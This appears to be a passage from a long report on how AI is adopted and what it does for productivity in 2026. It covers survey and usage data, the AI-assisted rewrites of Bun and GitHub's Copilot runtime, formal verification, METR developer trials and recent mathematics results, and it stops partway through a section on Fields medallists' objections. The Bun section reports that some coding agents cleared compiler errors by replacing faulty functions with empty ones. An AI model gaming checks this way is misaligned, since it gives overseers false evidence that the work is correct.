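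A person's occupation is a poor guide to whether they use AI. A common estimate of what AI can do predicts that 61% of medical secretaries would use it, but only 16.8% do, perhaps because they handle confidential records. Laundry and dry-cleaning workers use it about twice as much as predicted. Workers who have used AI for at least six months use it for more of their tasks than those who started more recently, and people whose jobs suit AI also use it more at home. Bick and his colleagues conclude that people have to learn to use AI by trying it, and that what they learn in one setting carries over to another.

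### What usage records show

Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *How Organizations Use AI*, studied usage records from January 2024 to March 2026 for ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's version for large organisations. Such records don't depend on people remembering how often they used a program. Three of the five authors work for OpenAI and the other two were paid contractors. Software sorted the messages by type of task so that no researcher read them. To compare employees, they used 17.4 million messages from 1,764 organisations, taken six months after each organisation started using ChatGPT Enterprise.

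They measured use in tokens, the pieces of words in which a model produces text. Between June 2025 and March 2026, output grew sevenfold. In firms that were already customers in June 2025, it grew about fourfold. For every token produced in June 2025, these firms produced about four in March 2026 and new customers produced about three, so existing customers accounted for about half of the growth. A fourfold rise in tokens may mean much less than a fourfold rise in benefit, because a newer model may write a longer answer to the same question.

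Customers are mostly large firms. Among American public companies, the median customer had 2,934 employees and $2.3 billion in revenue, compared with 424 employees and $210 million for firms without the product. But larger customers used the product less per employee, so a big contract doesn't show that a firm uses AI deeply. Within firms, trainees and other early-career workers sent eight or nine more messages a week than the average user, and executives sent fewer. More than half of active users did some documentation or technical writing in a given week.

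These records leave out everyone who uses a personal account, a competitor's product or no AI at all. They also cannot show what share of a firm's accountants use ChatGPT, because OpenAI does not know how many accountants the firm employs.

*The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) uses Anthropic's records, which cover individuals as well as businesses. It analysed a million conversations with Claude and compared countries by dividing each one's share of Claude use by its share of the world's working-age population, so a score of 1 means average use. Israel scored 7, Singapore 4.6, India 0.27 and Nigeria 0.2. Computer programming and mathematics accounted for 36% of conversations worldwide but more than half in India.

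Between the end of 2024 and August 2025, the share of conversations in which people handed Claude a complete task with little further discussion rose from 27% to 39%. Businesses that connect their own software to Claude handed over tasks in 77% of their use, compared with about half on the chat website. Claude is popular with programmers, so its users are not typical of AI users in general, and the 2025 data are old for this field.

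### Upgrading and adopting

A better model reaches existing users almost at once because it runs on the supplier's computers. When OpenAI replaces the model behind ChatGPT, a lawyer who already uses it can have the new model the next morning under the same contract. A law firm without ChatGPT first has to decide to buy it, check where clients' documents would go, find the money and train its staff. Redesigning work takes longer, because the firm has to decide who checks the drafts, what junior lawyers do instead and how to charge clients for work that now takes an hour.

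Usage records show that some adoption is quick. In early 2026, use of ChatGPT Enterprise accelerated among all groups of customers at once, whether they had joined in 2024 or late in 2025. If practice alone had caused this, the groups would have sped up at different times. Chatterji and his colleagues infer that something affected all customers together, and the obvious candidates are better models or new features. Claude's users also responded to new features. Anthropic added web search in March 2025, and by August the share of conversations about searching databases and other sources had risen from 0.03% to 0.49%.

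Organisations have been slow to redesign their work around AI. In McKinsey's survey, only about a quarter of respondents outside a small group of high performers said theirs had done so. AI agents, programs that carry out several steps by themselves, have spread unevenly. The share of large organisations using them widely in at least one function rose from 27% to 40% in a year, but among smaller ones it stayed at 22%. About 20% of respondents said running costs, including the cost of tokens, had limited their use of AI.

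The table converts the figures to yearly rates.

| Measure | Period | Change | Growth in a year at that pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of task that models can complete | recent trend | doubles every 3.6 months | 10-fold |
| Tokens, all ChatGPT Enterprise customers | June 2025 to March 2026 | 7-fold | 13-fold |
| Tokens, customers since June 2025 or earlier | June 2025 to March 2026 | 4-fold | 6-fold |
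| US firms that use AI | January to July 2026 | 17.7% to 21.7% | 50% |
| Working hours with generative AI | mid-2024 to spring 2026 | 4.1% to 6.3% | 28% |
| US adults under 65 who use generative AI | mid-2024 to spring 2026 | 44.6% to 61.8% | 20% |

AI systems' output is growing about as fast as their capability, but the share of human work that involves them is growing by about a quarter a year. This limits how much a better model can speed up work by itself. If a new model instantly did everything in the 6.3% of hours in which people now use AI, the bottleneck formula gives a speed-up of 1/(1 − 0.063) = 1.07, or 7%, for work as a whole. People may use a better model for more of their work, but if the share of hours keeps growing at 28% a year, it will not reach half until late 2034.

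### Effects on output

Studies of single tasks find substantial gains. Stanford HAI lists studies in which AI raised output by 50% for marketing staff, 26% for software developers and 14 or 15% for customer-support agents. In the best-known customer-support study, a software company introduced an AI assistant in stages, so economists could compare agents who had it with those who did not yet. Imas's *Who Uses AI (and How)?*, a review of research up to February 2026, contrasts such results with national statistics, which show few gains so far.

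Much of the contrast disappears once the gains are spread over all the work in the economy. In 2024 Bick and his colleagues found that people who used generative AI at work saved 5.4% of their hours. Only about a quarter of workers used it, so the saving was 1.4% of all hours, from which they estimated a possible productivity gain of 1.1% using a standard model of the economy. Applying the same ratio to the 2.2% of hours saved in 2026 gives a gain of about 1.7%. By this estimate, the gain has grown by roughly a quarter of a percentage point a year since 2024 on the current series. That is too small to pick out in the national figures, because productivity growth often varies by more than a full point from one year to the next.

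Some of the time that AI saves workers does not lead to more output. In the Chamber of Commerce Foundation's survey, 59% of small-business workers who used AI said they spent the time saved on more or better work, but 28% used it to avoid overtime and 23% for breaks or personal matters.

Comparisons between industries offer some evidence of a wider effect. In *Mind the Gap*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) found that productivity had grown faster in industries that used more AI, by similar amounts in Europe and the United States. They do not claim that AI caused the faster growth, and it may not have, because industries such as finance and software were often improving quickly before they adopted AI. According to TechInformed, a working paper from the Atlanta Fed also found productivity gains, which varied by sector.

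Executives report smaller productivity gains. In the survey of about 6,000 of them in four countries, they estimated on average that AI had raised sales per employee by 0.29% over the previous three years, according to @IT's *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026), an article in the Japanese trade press. In McKinsey's survey, 80% of respondents said AI had made them personally more productive, but only 37%, the same share as a year earlier, said it had raised their organisation's profits at all.

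AI's effects on employment are small overall but may be larger for some groups. Bonney and her colleagues found that AI had led to job cuts in only 2% of firms. Bick and his colleagues found no clear link between an industry's use of AI and its employment. But Stanford HAI reports that the number of software developers aged 22 to 25 has fallen by nearly 20% since 2024. Higher interest rates and earlier over-hiring by technology companies could explain part of that fall. In 2025, 32% of McKinsey's respondents expected AI to reduce their workforce within a year, about twice the share who later reported that it had.

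The effects of generative AI look small partly because economic statistics lag behind the technology, though optimists argue that this is the only reason. The statistics miss the hidden investment behind the productivity J-curve, and national accounts miss much of the benefit of free products. Stanford HAI estimates that in early 2026 generative AI gave American consumers $172 billion a year of value beyond what they paid for it, up 54% in a year. That equals only a little over half a percent of GDP.

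Users also report modest gains, which a lag in the statistics cannot explain. Workers' estimates of the time they saved last week add up to 2.2% of working hours, and those estimates do not rely on national accounts. Executives' reports are less reliable evidence, because their firms' accounts also record the cost of reorganisation before the benefits. But the executives in the four-country survey do not expect a surge soon, either. They forecast that AI will raise productivity by a total of 1.4% from 2026 to 2028, and 60% expect no effect.

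## Software development

Software developers have probably changed how they work faster than any other large occupation. In an October 2026 securities filing, Anthropic reported that its model Claude wrote over 90% of the code the company added in September, and that each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. Anthropic had reasons to publish impressive numbers, since it sells Claude to programmers and was about to sell its shares to the public. Few other companies rely on AI so heavily.

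These figures also measure the amount of code, not its value. Finished projects are better evidence, because an engineer can compare the time each one took with an estimate for doing the same job by hand.

### Eleven days for Bun

Developers use Bun to run, test and package programs written in JavaScript, the main programming language of the web. Jarred Sumner spent a year writing the first version in the language Zig. Zig programmers have to specify when a program releases each piece of memory, and Bun kept crashing or leaking memory because one of these instructions was missing or ran twice. The compiler for another language, Rust, catches many of these mistakes while turning the code into a runnable program.

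*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Claude translated all 535,496 lines of Bun's Zig code into Rust in 11 days in May 2026. Sumner first spent about three hours working out with Claude how to express common Zig patterns in Rust, and tested the resulting guide on three of the 1,448 files. Then up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once. For each file, one copy wrote the translation, two looked for errors in it, and a fourth made the corrections. The reviewing copies saw only the new code, not the reasoning of the copy that wrote it. At its peak Claude produced 1,300 lines a minute, though Sumner says that none of the code worked yet.

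The translation took about two days, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* The agents then had to fix about 16,000 compiler errors, followed by hundreds of failing tests. Bun's tests do not depend on the language Bun is written in, so the same tests could check both the Zig and Rust versions. They make more than a million checks on each operating system. Within two days of the first full run, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23, and on 14 May every test passed on all six platforms.

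When the agents made mistakes, Sumner changed their instructions instead of correcting the code by hand. Two minutes into the full run, several agents were undoing one another's work with version-control commands, so he banned those commands. Later, some agents got rid of compiler errors by replacing the faulty functions with empty ones. He told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification.

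Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. Doing a year's work in 11 days is a ratio of 33 to 1, the closest figure so far to the 52 to 1 in the saying about AI. But Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used a model that the company had not yet released. The year is also his own guess, and he says the team would never have started the project by hand.

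The 11 days ended when Sumner merged the code into the main version of the program, before Bun released it. By 8 July the team had put the Rust version through 11 rounds of security review and fixed all 19 known faults that the port had introduced, but it was still a preview. Anthropic had been using the Rust version in one of its own products since 17 June, 45 days after the work began. Counting to that date gives a ratio of about 8 to 1, or slightly more if a port by hand would have needed a similar trial period.

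### GitHub's slower route

GitHub, which Microsoft owns, took a more cautious approach to rewriting the software that runs its Copilot agents. The team replaced one component at a time, in 128 separate changes according to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026). The Microsoft engineer who led the work moved the program from TypeScript to more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about 14.5 weeks, and says in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026) that a rewrite of this size was not affordable before agents.

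The team published 135 releases in the meantime. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) estimates that the work took about $120,000 in tokens and three weeks of Toub's time.

GitHub advertised the project as the work of "just one engineer and a team of agents". Jovanović (2026) writes in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* that this is true only in a narrow sense, because Toub's colleagues reviewed the work and built the parts that connect the new program to other software.

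| | Bun | GitHub Copilot runtime |
|---|---|---|
| Rust code | about 780,000 lines | more than 800,000 lines |
| Time | 11 days to merge | 14.5 weeks |
| Cost of AI use | about $165,000 | about $120,000 |
| Engineer's estimate for the same work by hand | three engineers for a year | a whole team for one or two years |
| Ratio of calendar time | 33 to 1 | between 4 and 7 to 1 |

The two programs are similar in size, but GitHub's took nine times as long, partly because the team kept a working product throughout and fitted each new piece to the old ones. Other companies have also finished large rewrites quickly. Engineer's Codex reports that six engineers at Shopify rebuilt its Shop app in 12 weeks, and that X rewrote its web application in under six months with the help of agents.

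### Why software changed first

Nearly everything a programmer works on is already text in a computer. An AI agent can read the program, its tests, its error messages and the record of past changes without anyone first collecting or converting them. In most other fields, that preparation is part of the complementary investment that slows the adoption of AI.

With automated tests, an agent can find out within seconds or minutes whether a change works and, if it doesn't, try again without waiting for a person. The same tests make programming one of the easiest skills to train.

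Mistakes are also easy to reverse. Version-control systems keep every earlier state of a program, and a team can try a new version on a few willing users before giving it to everyone. GitHub, for example, left the fastest way of running its new program optional. Some mistakes cannot be undone, however, such as a faulty program leaking customers' data.

Finally, programmers build the tools they use, so the companies that make these tools have users on staff who need no salesman or training course to find out what the tools can do. Anthropic's Claude Code, an agent that writes software, began as a side project of one engineer, Boris Cherny. It runs on Bun, so Anthropic was improving its own coding agent when it paid for the port. GitHub used Copilot to rewrite Copilot. When GitHub released its cloud-based coding agent in May 2025, a team at Microsoft began testing it on .NET, a programming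 platform with millions of lines of code.

Rewriting existing software suits AI agents better than almost any other programming job. In 2000 the software writer Joel Spolsky called Netscape's decision to rewrite its code from scratch "the single worst strategic mistake" a software company can make. A rewrite used to occupy a team for a year or more while competitors added features. Agents have made rewrites much cheaper, and the old program provides a complete example of what the new one has to do. Engineer's Codex points out that a new product has no such example, because people discover what they want partly by trying it. Agents still tend to miss undocumented behaviour of the old program.

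Microsoft has advertised a goal of "1 engineer, 1 month, 1 million lines of code" for replacing its old C and C++ programs by 2030. Van Deursen, in *Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer*, calls it dangerously naive to suggest that a few engineers with AI can modernise millions of lines of code in months, and worries that board members in government and finance will believe it. Sumner has since rewritten a program at about 1.5 million lines a month, faster than Microsoft's goal, but he had written the original and had a million automated checks to test the new version. A bank whose payment system dates from the 1980s may have few tests for it and no remaining staff who wrote it.

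### Proofs for 123 libraries

Formal verification proves mathematically that a program has some property for every input the proof covers, whereas a test shows only that the program works on the inputs somebody tried. Verification used to take so much work that it was done for only a few critical programs. The best-known is seL4, a kernel (the core of an operating system) with fewer than 10,000 lines of C code, which took about 20 person-years to verify.

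Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, collections of code that other programs reuse. Anthropic worked with Theorem, a verification company. The libraries came from Google's OSS-Fuzz project (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026). That project runs "fuzz tests", which feed a program huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to see whether it crashes.

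Claude turned each fuzz test from a search for an input that causes a failure into a precise statement that no input within certain limits can cause one. It then wrote proofs for 239 points where data enters the libraries, and a separate program, Rocq, checked every step. RBC-Ukraine's Russian-language article *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* ("Hidden errors in software") lists some of the bugs that Claude found along the way. One, in an image decoder, appeared only with an input of about 64 megabytes and more than two gigabytes of memory, so years of random testing had missed it. Claude fixed the bugs it found and wrote new proofs for the corrected programs.

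The 123 proofs establish less about each library than the seL4 proof established about the kernel. The seL4 team proved that the kernel does what its specification requires, while Claude proved only that the libraries do not fail in certain ways. For example, a decoder proven never to crash could still produce the wrong picture. Claude's proofs also cover only programs that do one thing at a time on one type of processor, RISC-V, in a simplified model of Linux. Still, AI has made at least this limited form of verification practical for ordinary software, which was rarely verified before.

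Even as proofs become easier to produce, people still have to decide what to prove. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, discuss an experiment in which Cherny asked a model to express part of Anthropic's software in formal languages. A couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of corrections. Tolmach and Klaus call the bugs real and the method excellent for finding them, but say it does not yet establish that the code is correct. A proof covers only its own description of the program and the properties somebody chose, so the bottleneck has moved to writing those descriptions well. The company they work for sells this expertise, but people without that interest agree. Metz, in *Cyber Defence*, notes that someone first has to define how an application should behave, and that its designers cannot anticipate everything real users will do.

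People had already answered part of that question for the OSS-Fuzz libraries by writing fuzz tests. Like Bun's test suite, these tests reflected years of work defining what counts as a failure, and AI could use them at once.

### Trials with experienced developers

METR's randomised trial of early 2025 is the most careful measurement of how AI affected programmers, although the tools have changed greatly since. It recruited 16 developers who had worked on their large open-source projects for about five years on average. They listed 246 tasks they intended to do, such as fixing bugs and adding features, which took about two hours each on average. For each task, METR decided at random whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, most used the editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

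The tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and after finishing they still believed it had saved them 20%. The 95% confidence interval was wide, from 2% to 39% longer. The developers also knew their code so well that an AI could add little. Their wrong estimates matter beyond software because surveys of time saved with AI, including those that put it at about 2% of all working hours, rely on the same kind of guess.

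METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a follow-up that METR published in February 2026. It concludes that newer models probably do speed developers up substantially. In the raw estimates, developers from the first trial took 18% less time and new recruits took 4% less. Both margins of error included zero, but METR believes the true gains were larger.

One reason is that some developers refused to take part, or kept certain tasks out of the trial, because they expected AI to help and did not want to risk working without it. If a developer has ten tasks that each take ten hours by hand, and AI halves the time for five of them but does not speed up the rest, the true saving is 25%. If the developer leaves three of those five out of the trial, the measured saving is only 14%.

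The other problem is that developers now run several agents at once. A developer might supervise agents on two tasks and finish both in three hours, when each would have taken two hours by hand. A trial that times each task separately would show AI slowing the work, although the developer finished an hour sooner. METR therefore now considers this type of trial unreliable and is looking at other methods, such as analysing records of what coding agents did.

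Measuring the output of whole projects avoids the problem of timing single tasks. Hao He and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University compared open-source projects that had adopted Cursor with similar projects that had not. The adopters worked much faster at first, but the gain did not last, while their code became permanently more complex and produced more warnings from automatic checks. That study, which first appeared in late 2025, also concerns older tools. Newer agents can do some of the cleaning up themselves, although METR's experiment suggests that project maintainers would still reject many of the agents' changes.

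### Real tasks at OpenAI and Google

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam compares METR's time horizons with records of how employees use AI. In September 2026, OpenAI published monthly success rates for tasks of different lengths, which it updated in November. Google DeepMind released a similar chart for a single period. Agents succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI.

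Naam had already raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous requests, unsolvable tasks and faulty tools. The time horizons he derived from AI test scores, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, were still 33 times as long as the task lengths at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google. The original *AI 2027* scenario, which forecast extremely fast AI progress, was more than 100 times too high.

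METR's 27-hour horizon can't be compared directly with the 16 minutes, because it is for a 50% success rate, at which the 16 minutes would become about two hours. Naam's ratio of 33 compares horizons at the same 80% success rate, but part of it comes from different definitions of task length. METR times newcomers to a project, and Naam reports an estimate that a specialist could be up to ten times faster. If the full factor of ten applied, the unexplained gap would be about threefold at OpenAI and fourfold at Google, and the messiness of real work could plausibly account for that.

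A constant gap would delay progress without slowing it. At a doubling every 3.6 months, a 33-fold difference is about five doublings, or 18 months. Naam's more important claim is that the gap is widening, but the only evidence is the slow growth of OpenAI's 80% horizon from June to October, since Google's chart has no earlier period for comparison. The trend would have predicted little more than one doubling in those four months, and a change in the mix of tasks could easily hide that much growth.

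OpenAI's own data also contain evidence against him. Its agents' success rate on tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% to 46% in seven months. If the curve relating success rate to task length kept its usual shape, their time horizon grew 4.5-fold, doubling about every three months, as fast as METR's trend. Both results can be true if most of the growth came before June, or if agents became much better at long tasks while still failing at some short ones, for example by misunderstanding vague requests.

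Others have used Naam's comparison mainly to argue about how soon AI will transform society. Hanania's *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think* cites it against a critic who thinks trends in METR's measurements and similar tests imply "very short timelines". METR's finding of acceleration at Anthropic supports the other side. It surprised people who follow the subject closely, as Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out before Naam's article appeared. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

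Naam and METR measure different things, so both can be right. Models that improve faster do not necessarily do better on the jobs employees give them, and employees may give better models harder jobs. OpenAI's records are closer to daily work, while METR's tests are comparable across models.

### What lines of code leave out

Anthropic's engineers contribute over 45 times as much code as in 2024, but METR judged the company's progress to be only about twice as fast as before. The two baselines differ slightly, but not enough to explain the gap. The bottleneck formula could explain it. If half of all work became 45 times faster and the other half did not change, the whole would be 1.96 times faster. Nobody has shown that Anthropic's work divides this way, but a large rise in code is compatible with a modest rise in overall speed.

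More code also does not mean proportionally more value. When code took more work to write, teams wrote what mattered most. Engineer's Codex recommends using agents to clear the backlog of small bugs and annoyances that never justified a week of an engineer's time. Fixing 20 of them is useful, but the twentieth fix is probably less valuable than the first. The Bun and Copilot ports are about the same size, yet Bun became only 2 to 5% faster at typical work, while the Copilot program ran 3 to 21 times faster in GitHub's tests. Bun's users benefited more from the new version's 128 bug fixes. Even the amount of code can be uncertain. Smith's headline puts the proofs Claude wrote for the 123 libraries at 180 million lines, while *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) puts them at a billion.

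Anthropic's two figures are also hard to reconcile. If Claude wrote exactly 90% of 45 times as much code, people wrote 4.5 times an engineer's total output in 2024. Engineers who mostly direct agents are unlikely to be typing that much more than before. Either Claude's share is closer to 98%, or the two figures count different things.

In the Bun port, writing the code took about two of the 11 days. If Claude had written it instantly, the project would still have taken about nine days, most of them spent making the code compile and pass its tests. That work was fast because a computer could check it. Specifying, reviewing and integrating software still depend largely on people, and these steps now limit how fast software can be developed.

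A developer who reviews code carefully might read 400 lines an hour. At that rate, GitHub's 800,000 lines would have taken 2,000 hours, or about one person's working year. According to Jovanović, no human read them all. Sumner did not read all of Bun's new code either, but he read much of it beside the original and checked that the reviewing agents were catching errors. Not having people read every line kept both projects fast, but it works only where good tests exist and a missed mistake is tolerable.

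AI can find security flaws faster than people can review them. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its model Claude Mythos Preview to a group of companies so they could find weaknesses in important software before attackers did. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, and by late May the model had found 6,202 flaws in them that it rated as serious. Anthropic and six security firms had checked 1,752 of these and confirmed more than 90%. The projects' maintainers, many of them volunteers, then had to understand and repair each flaw, and Anthropic described them as a major bottleneck. AI can write many of the repairs, but a maintainer still has to decide whether each one is safe to accept.

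Specifying what to build is hardest to speed up when nobody can say in advance what a good result looks like, as when METR asked models to design new tests of AI. Newsroom America reported that Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist long sceptical of claims based on AI benchmarks, told MIT Technology Review he was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks.

Integration takes time even after the code is finished, because other people have to install it and adjust their own systems. One of the flaws that Mythos found was in wolfSSL, a library that billions of devices use to encrypt their communications. It would let an attacker impersonate a bank's website. The maintainers have released a fix, but each device stays vulnerable until its manufacturer or owner installs it.

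## Mathematics

Mathematics comes closer than any other field to a year's progress in a week because it avoids several of the steps that slow down software. Theorems don't need to be installed, and computers can check their proofs. In July 2025 the best AI models were solving problems meant for secondary-school students. Sixteen months later, a mathematician working with Anthropic's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859.

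### From the Olympiad to the Riemann hypothesis

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest of six hard problems for secondary-school students. In July 2024 two Google DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, solved four of the six, but people first had to translate the problems into a formal language, and one solution took three days. A year later, several models solved five. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) calls that summer the tipping point. The result persuaded mathematicians to try models they had dismissed as too error-prone. It did not prove that AI could do research, because Olympiad problems have known answers.

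On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that a model had disproved the unit distance conjecture, which Paul Erdős posed in 1946 about how many pairs in a set of points can lie exactly one unit apart. Within a week, human researchers had adapted the method to disprove another major conjecture, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* (2026). In July, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture after a weekend of working with AI. That conjecture is about when a system of polynomial equations can be run backwards.

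On 8 September OpenAI announced that it had solved one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered a million dollars each since 2000. The problem concerns the Navier-Stokes equations for the flow of fluids. Thousands of AI agents worked on it for 88 hours, according to The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field* (2026). Putting the proof into a form that a computer could check took another 17 hours. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University accused OpenAI of copying an approach that he and Alpöge had spent months developing. OpenAI denied having had access to their work. If Buckmaster is right, the 88 hours leave out most of the time the solution took.

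On 6 October OpenAI released more than 700 papers on about 300 open problems. One proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. The full hypothesis specifies where a certain function equals zero, which determines how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Alpöge released a proof of the full hypothesis on 20 November after about six weeks of work with Claude. He suggested directions and Claude developed the arguments. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Claude was far ahead of him by the end.

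Almost nobody had expected this so soon. Terence Tao of UCLA, who won the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, had recently suggested 2050 as the date for a proof with AI. Experienced forecasters had given a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of the year, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*.

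### The Fourier transform

OpenAI's October release also included a result about the Fourier transform, which computer scientists found as startling as the results about famous conjectures. The Fourier transform splits a signal, such as a sound recording, into its frequencies. The obvious calculation for a signal of n measurements takes about n² steps. In 1965 James Cooley and John Tukey published the fast Fourier transform, which takes about n log n. For a million measurements, that means roughly 20 million steps instead of a trillion. Nobody had improved on n log n since, and many researchers thought it was the limit. Jacques Morgenstern proved in 1973 that it was, but only for calculations that never multiply by large numbers.

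The computer scientist Scott Aaronson described in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) how OpenAI's algorithms beat n log n by a tiny margin, both for the Fourier transform and for multiplying whole numbers. David Harvey, who helped find the first n log n multiplication method, explained in a note on the new algorithm that most experts had believed this speed was the best possible for multiplication too.

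On 24 November OpenAI settled the question for the Fourier transform in the standard linear-circuit model, which counts only additions and multiplications by fixed numbers. According to Andreas Maier's *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (December 2026), transforming n measurements takes about n√(log n) steps, and no method can do better. For a million measurements, the factor of 20 falls to about 4.5, ignoring a constant that the formula leaves out.

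OpenAI published this proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical argument. The check matters most for the second half of the claim. Anyone can run a new algorithm and count its steps, but no experiment can show that a faster one does not exist. The proof covers every possible circuit in the model but not the time a real computer spends moving data, so the new method may never make a phone or a scanner faster.

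### Why the field could move so fast

Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis consists of 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files. Volunteers checked it in a day. They confirmed that all the files compiled, that the final statement matched the standard definition of the Riemann hypothesis, and that the proof relied on no unproven assumptions. Several independently written checking programs also accepted the proof.

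On the day Alpöge announced his proof, Ravi Vakil of Stanford announced another, which Alessandro Maria Masullo had written without AI. Masullo had shown the 900-page draft to other mathematicians months earlier, and they are still working through it. Checking 900 pages of ordinary mathematical prose takes people months, but a computer can check 17 million lines overnight because each line only has to follow from earlier ones by fixed rules.

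Cheap checking also makes failure cheap. If an AI has a chance p of solving a problem in one attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If p is one in a thousand and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 5,000 attempts succeeds is 99.3%. A bank could not use a fraud detector that was wrong 999 times in 1,000, but a mathematician can use a prover that fails that often if a computer throws out the wrong answers. Real attempts are not independent, because a model that lacks a necessary idea will usually lack it every time. Still, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus solved nine of 353 open Erdős problems, according to The Indian Express' *Why hundreds of mathematicians have backed a declaration against unchecked AI use*. That 2.5% success rate would be useless in most jobs, but here it produced nine new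 theorems.

Mathematicians also need no laboratory, patients or permits, and their raw material is text that the models have already read.

### Disclosure in new papers

Mathematicians changed how they work almost as abruptly. The main evidence is how many say in their papers that they used AI. *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use* (Abrishami, 2026) found that 4% of the mathematics papers posted in April 2026 on arXiv, the website where researchers post work before publication, acknowledged using AI. By August the share was 25%, and in 6% of that month's papers, mathematicians credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research. Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* reported that about half of papers disclosed AI contributions by late November. A year earlier, the share was probably below 4%.

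These counts may define AI use differently, which would affect the totals. De Bie (2026), in *On AI statements in mathematics papers*, checked all 152 papers posted in two branches of mathematics between 14 and 18 September. In 53 of them (35%), the authors had used AI for the mathematics itself, and in another eight only for language, typesetting or figures. Counting all uses raises the share to 40%. Six papers stated that the authors had used no AI, and the other 85 had no statement about it.

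Some of the 85 that did not report using AI surely used it too. In a study of more than 75,000 papers from all fields, researchers at Peking University found that only one in 40 of those suspected of using AI writing tools disclosed it, according to Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed* (2026). So part of the reported rise in mathematics may come from people disclosing AI use more often. De Bie asked for a statement on each of the 152 papers, and several authors promised to add one. The publisher Springer has told a journal he helps edit that it will make such statements compulsory by the end of the year, which will raise the figures again even if AI use stays the same.

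Even so, adoption has been remarkably fast. The share of American workers using a computer on the job took nine years to rise from 25% to 46%. By the counts above, the share of mathematics papers that disclosed AI use rose from 25% in August to about half by late November, roughly 30 times as fast. The comparison makes AI adoption look faster than it was, because it compares papers with people, and people who use AI may write more papers. It also leaves out the years before August. By April 2026, mathematicians had had access to ChatGPT for more than three years, and most of them found little use for it in research until the models could do research.

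### Equivalent years in mathematics

These results can be crudely converted into equivalent years. Between 2000 and 2025, mathematicians solved one Millennium problem, the Poincaré conjecture, which Grigori Perelman proved in 2002 and 2003. In 2026 AI helped to solve two. At the earlier rate of one in 26 years, two solutions would take 52 years, which matches the saying's ratio of a year to a week.

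The match is a coincidence. One event in 26 years is far too few to establish a rate. A standard 95% confidence interval for the old rate runs from one problem every five years to one every thousand years, so 2026 could equal anywhere from about 9 to 2,000 years of progress at the old rate. Measuring progress in other units gives different answers.

| Unit | Earlier pace | 2026 | Equivalent years |
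|---|---|---|---|
| Millennium problems solved | one in 26 years | two | 52 |
| Time the Riemann hypothesis had been open | one year per year | 167 years | 167 |
| Order of growth of steps in the Fourier transform | no change since 1965 | n log n to n√(log n) | undefined |
| Papers submitted to arXiv, all subjects | up 9.6% a year, 2016 to 2024 | up 51% in a year | 4.5 |

The number of years a problem stayed open is the worst of these measures. Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem in 1994, more than 350 years after Fermat stated it, but mathematics did not advance by 350 years in 1994. Mathematicians may make no headway on a problem for a century and then solve it quickly once someone has developed the right tools, and those tools are part of the earlier progress.

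The Fourier transform shows the opposite failure, because its old rate of improvement was zero and no one can divide by zero.

The solved problems are also a selected sample. Google DeepMind reported how many problems its system had tried, but AI companies more often announce only their successes. They also have commercial reasons to choose famous problems, and Anthropic's shares began trading in the week of the Riemann proof. People were already making progress on some of the problems. OpenAI presented the soficity problem, a question about infinite groups, as a long-standing obstacle, but Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reports that two recent papers by people had brought it closer to a solution. If Masullo's proof turns out to be correct, AI brought the proof of the Riemann hypothesis forward by months at most.

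A more useful comparison is how long the same work takes with and without AI. Abhishek Saha of Queen Mary University of London spent a day with GPT-5.5 Pro on routine work that used to take him weeks. If it used to take three working weeks, the ratio is 15 to 1, well short of the 52 to 1 between a year and a week. This is one mathematician's estimate for the kind of work that suits AI best.

### The medallists' objection

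On 11 September 2026, three days after the Navier-Stokes announcement, 25 Fields Medal winners, including Tao, published the declaration *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI could now solve major open problems, but objected that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding, as quoted in Mint's *OpenAI vs Mathematicians*.

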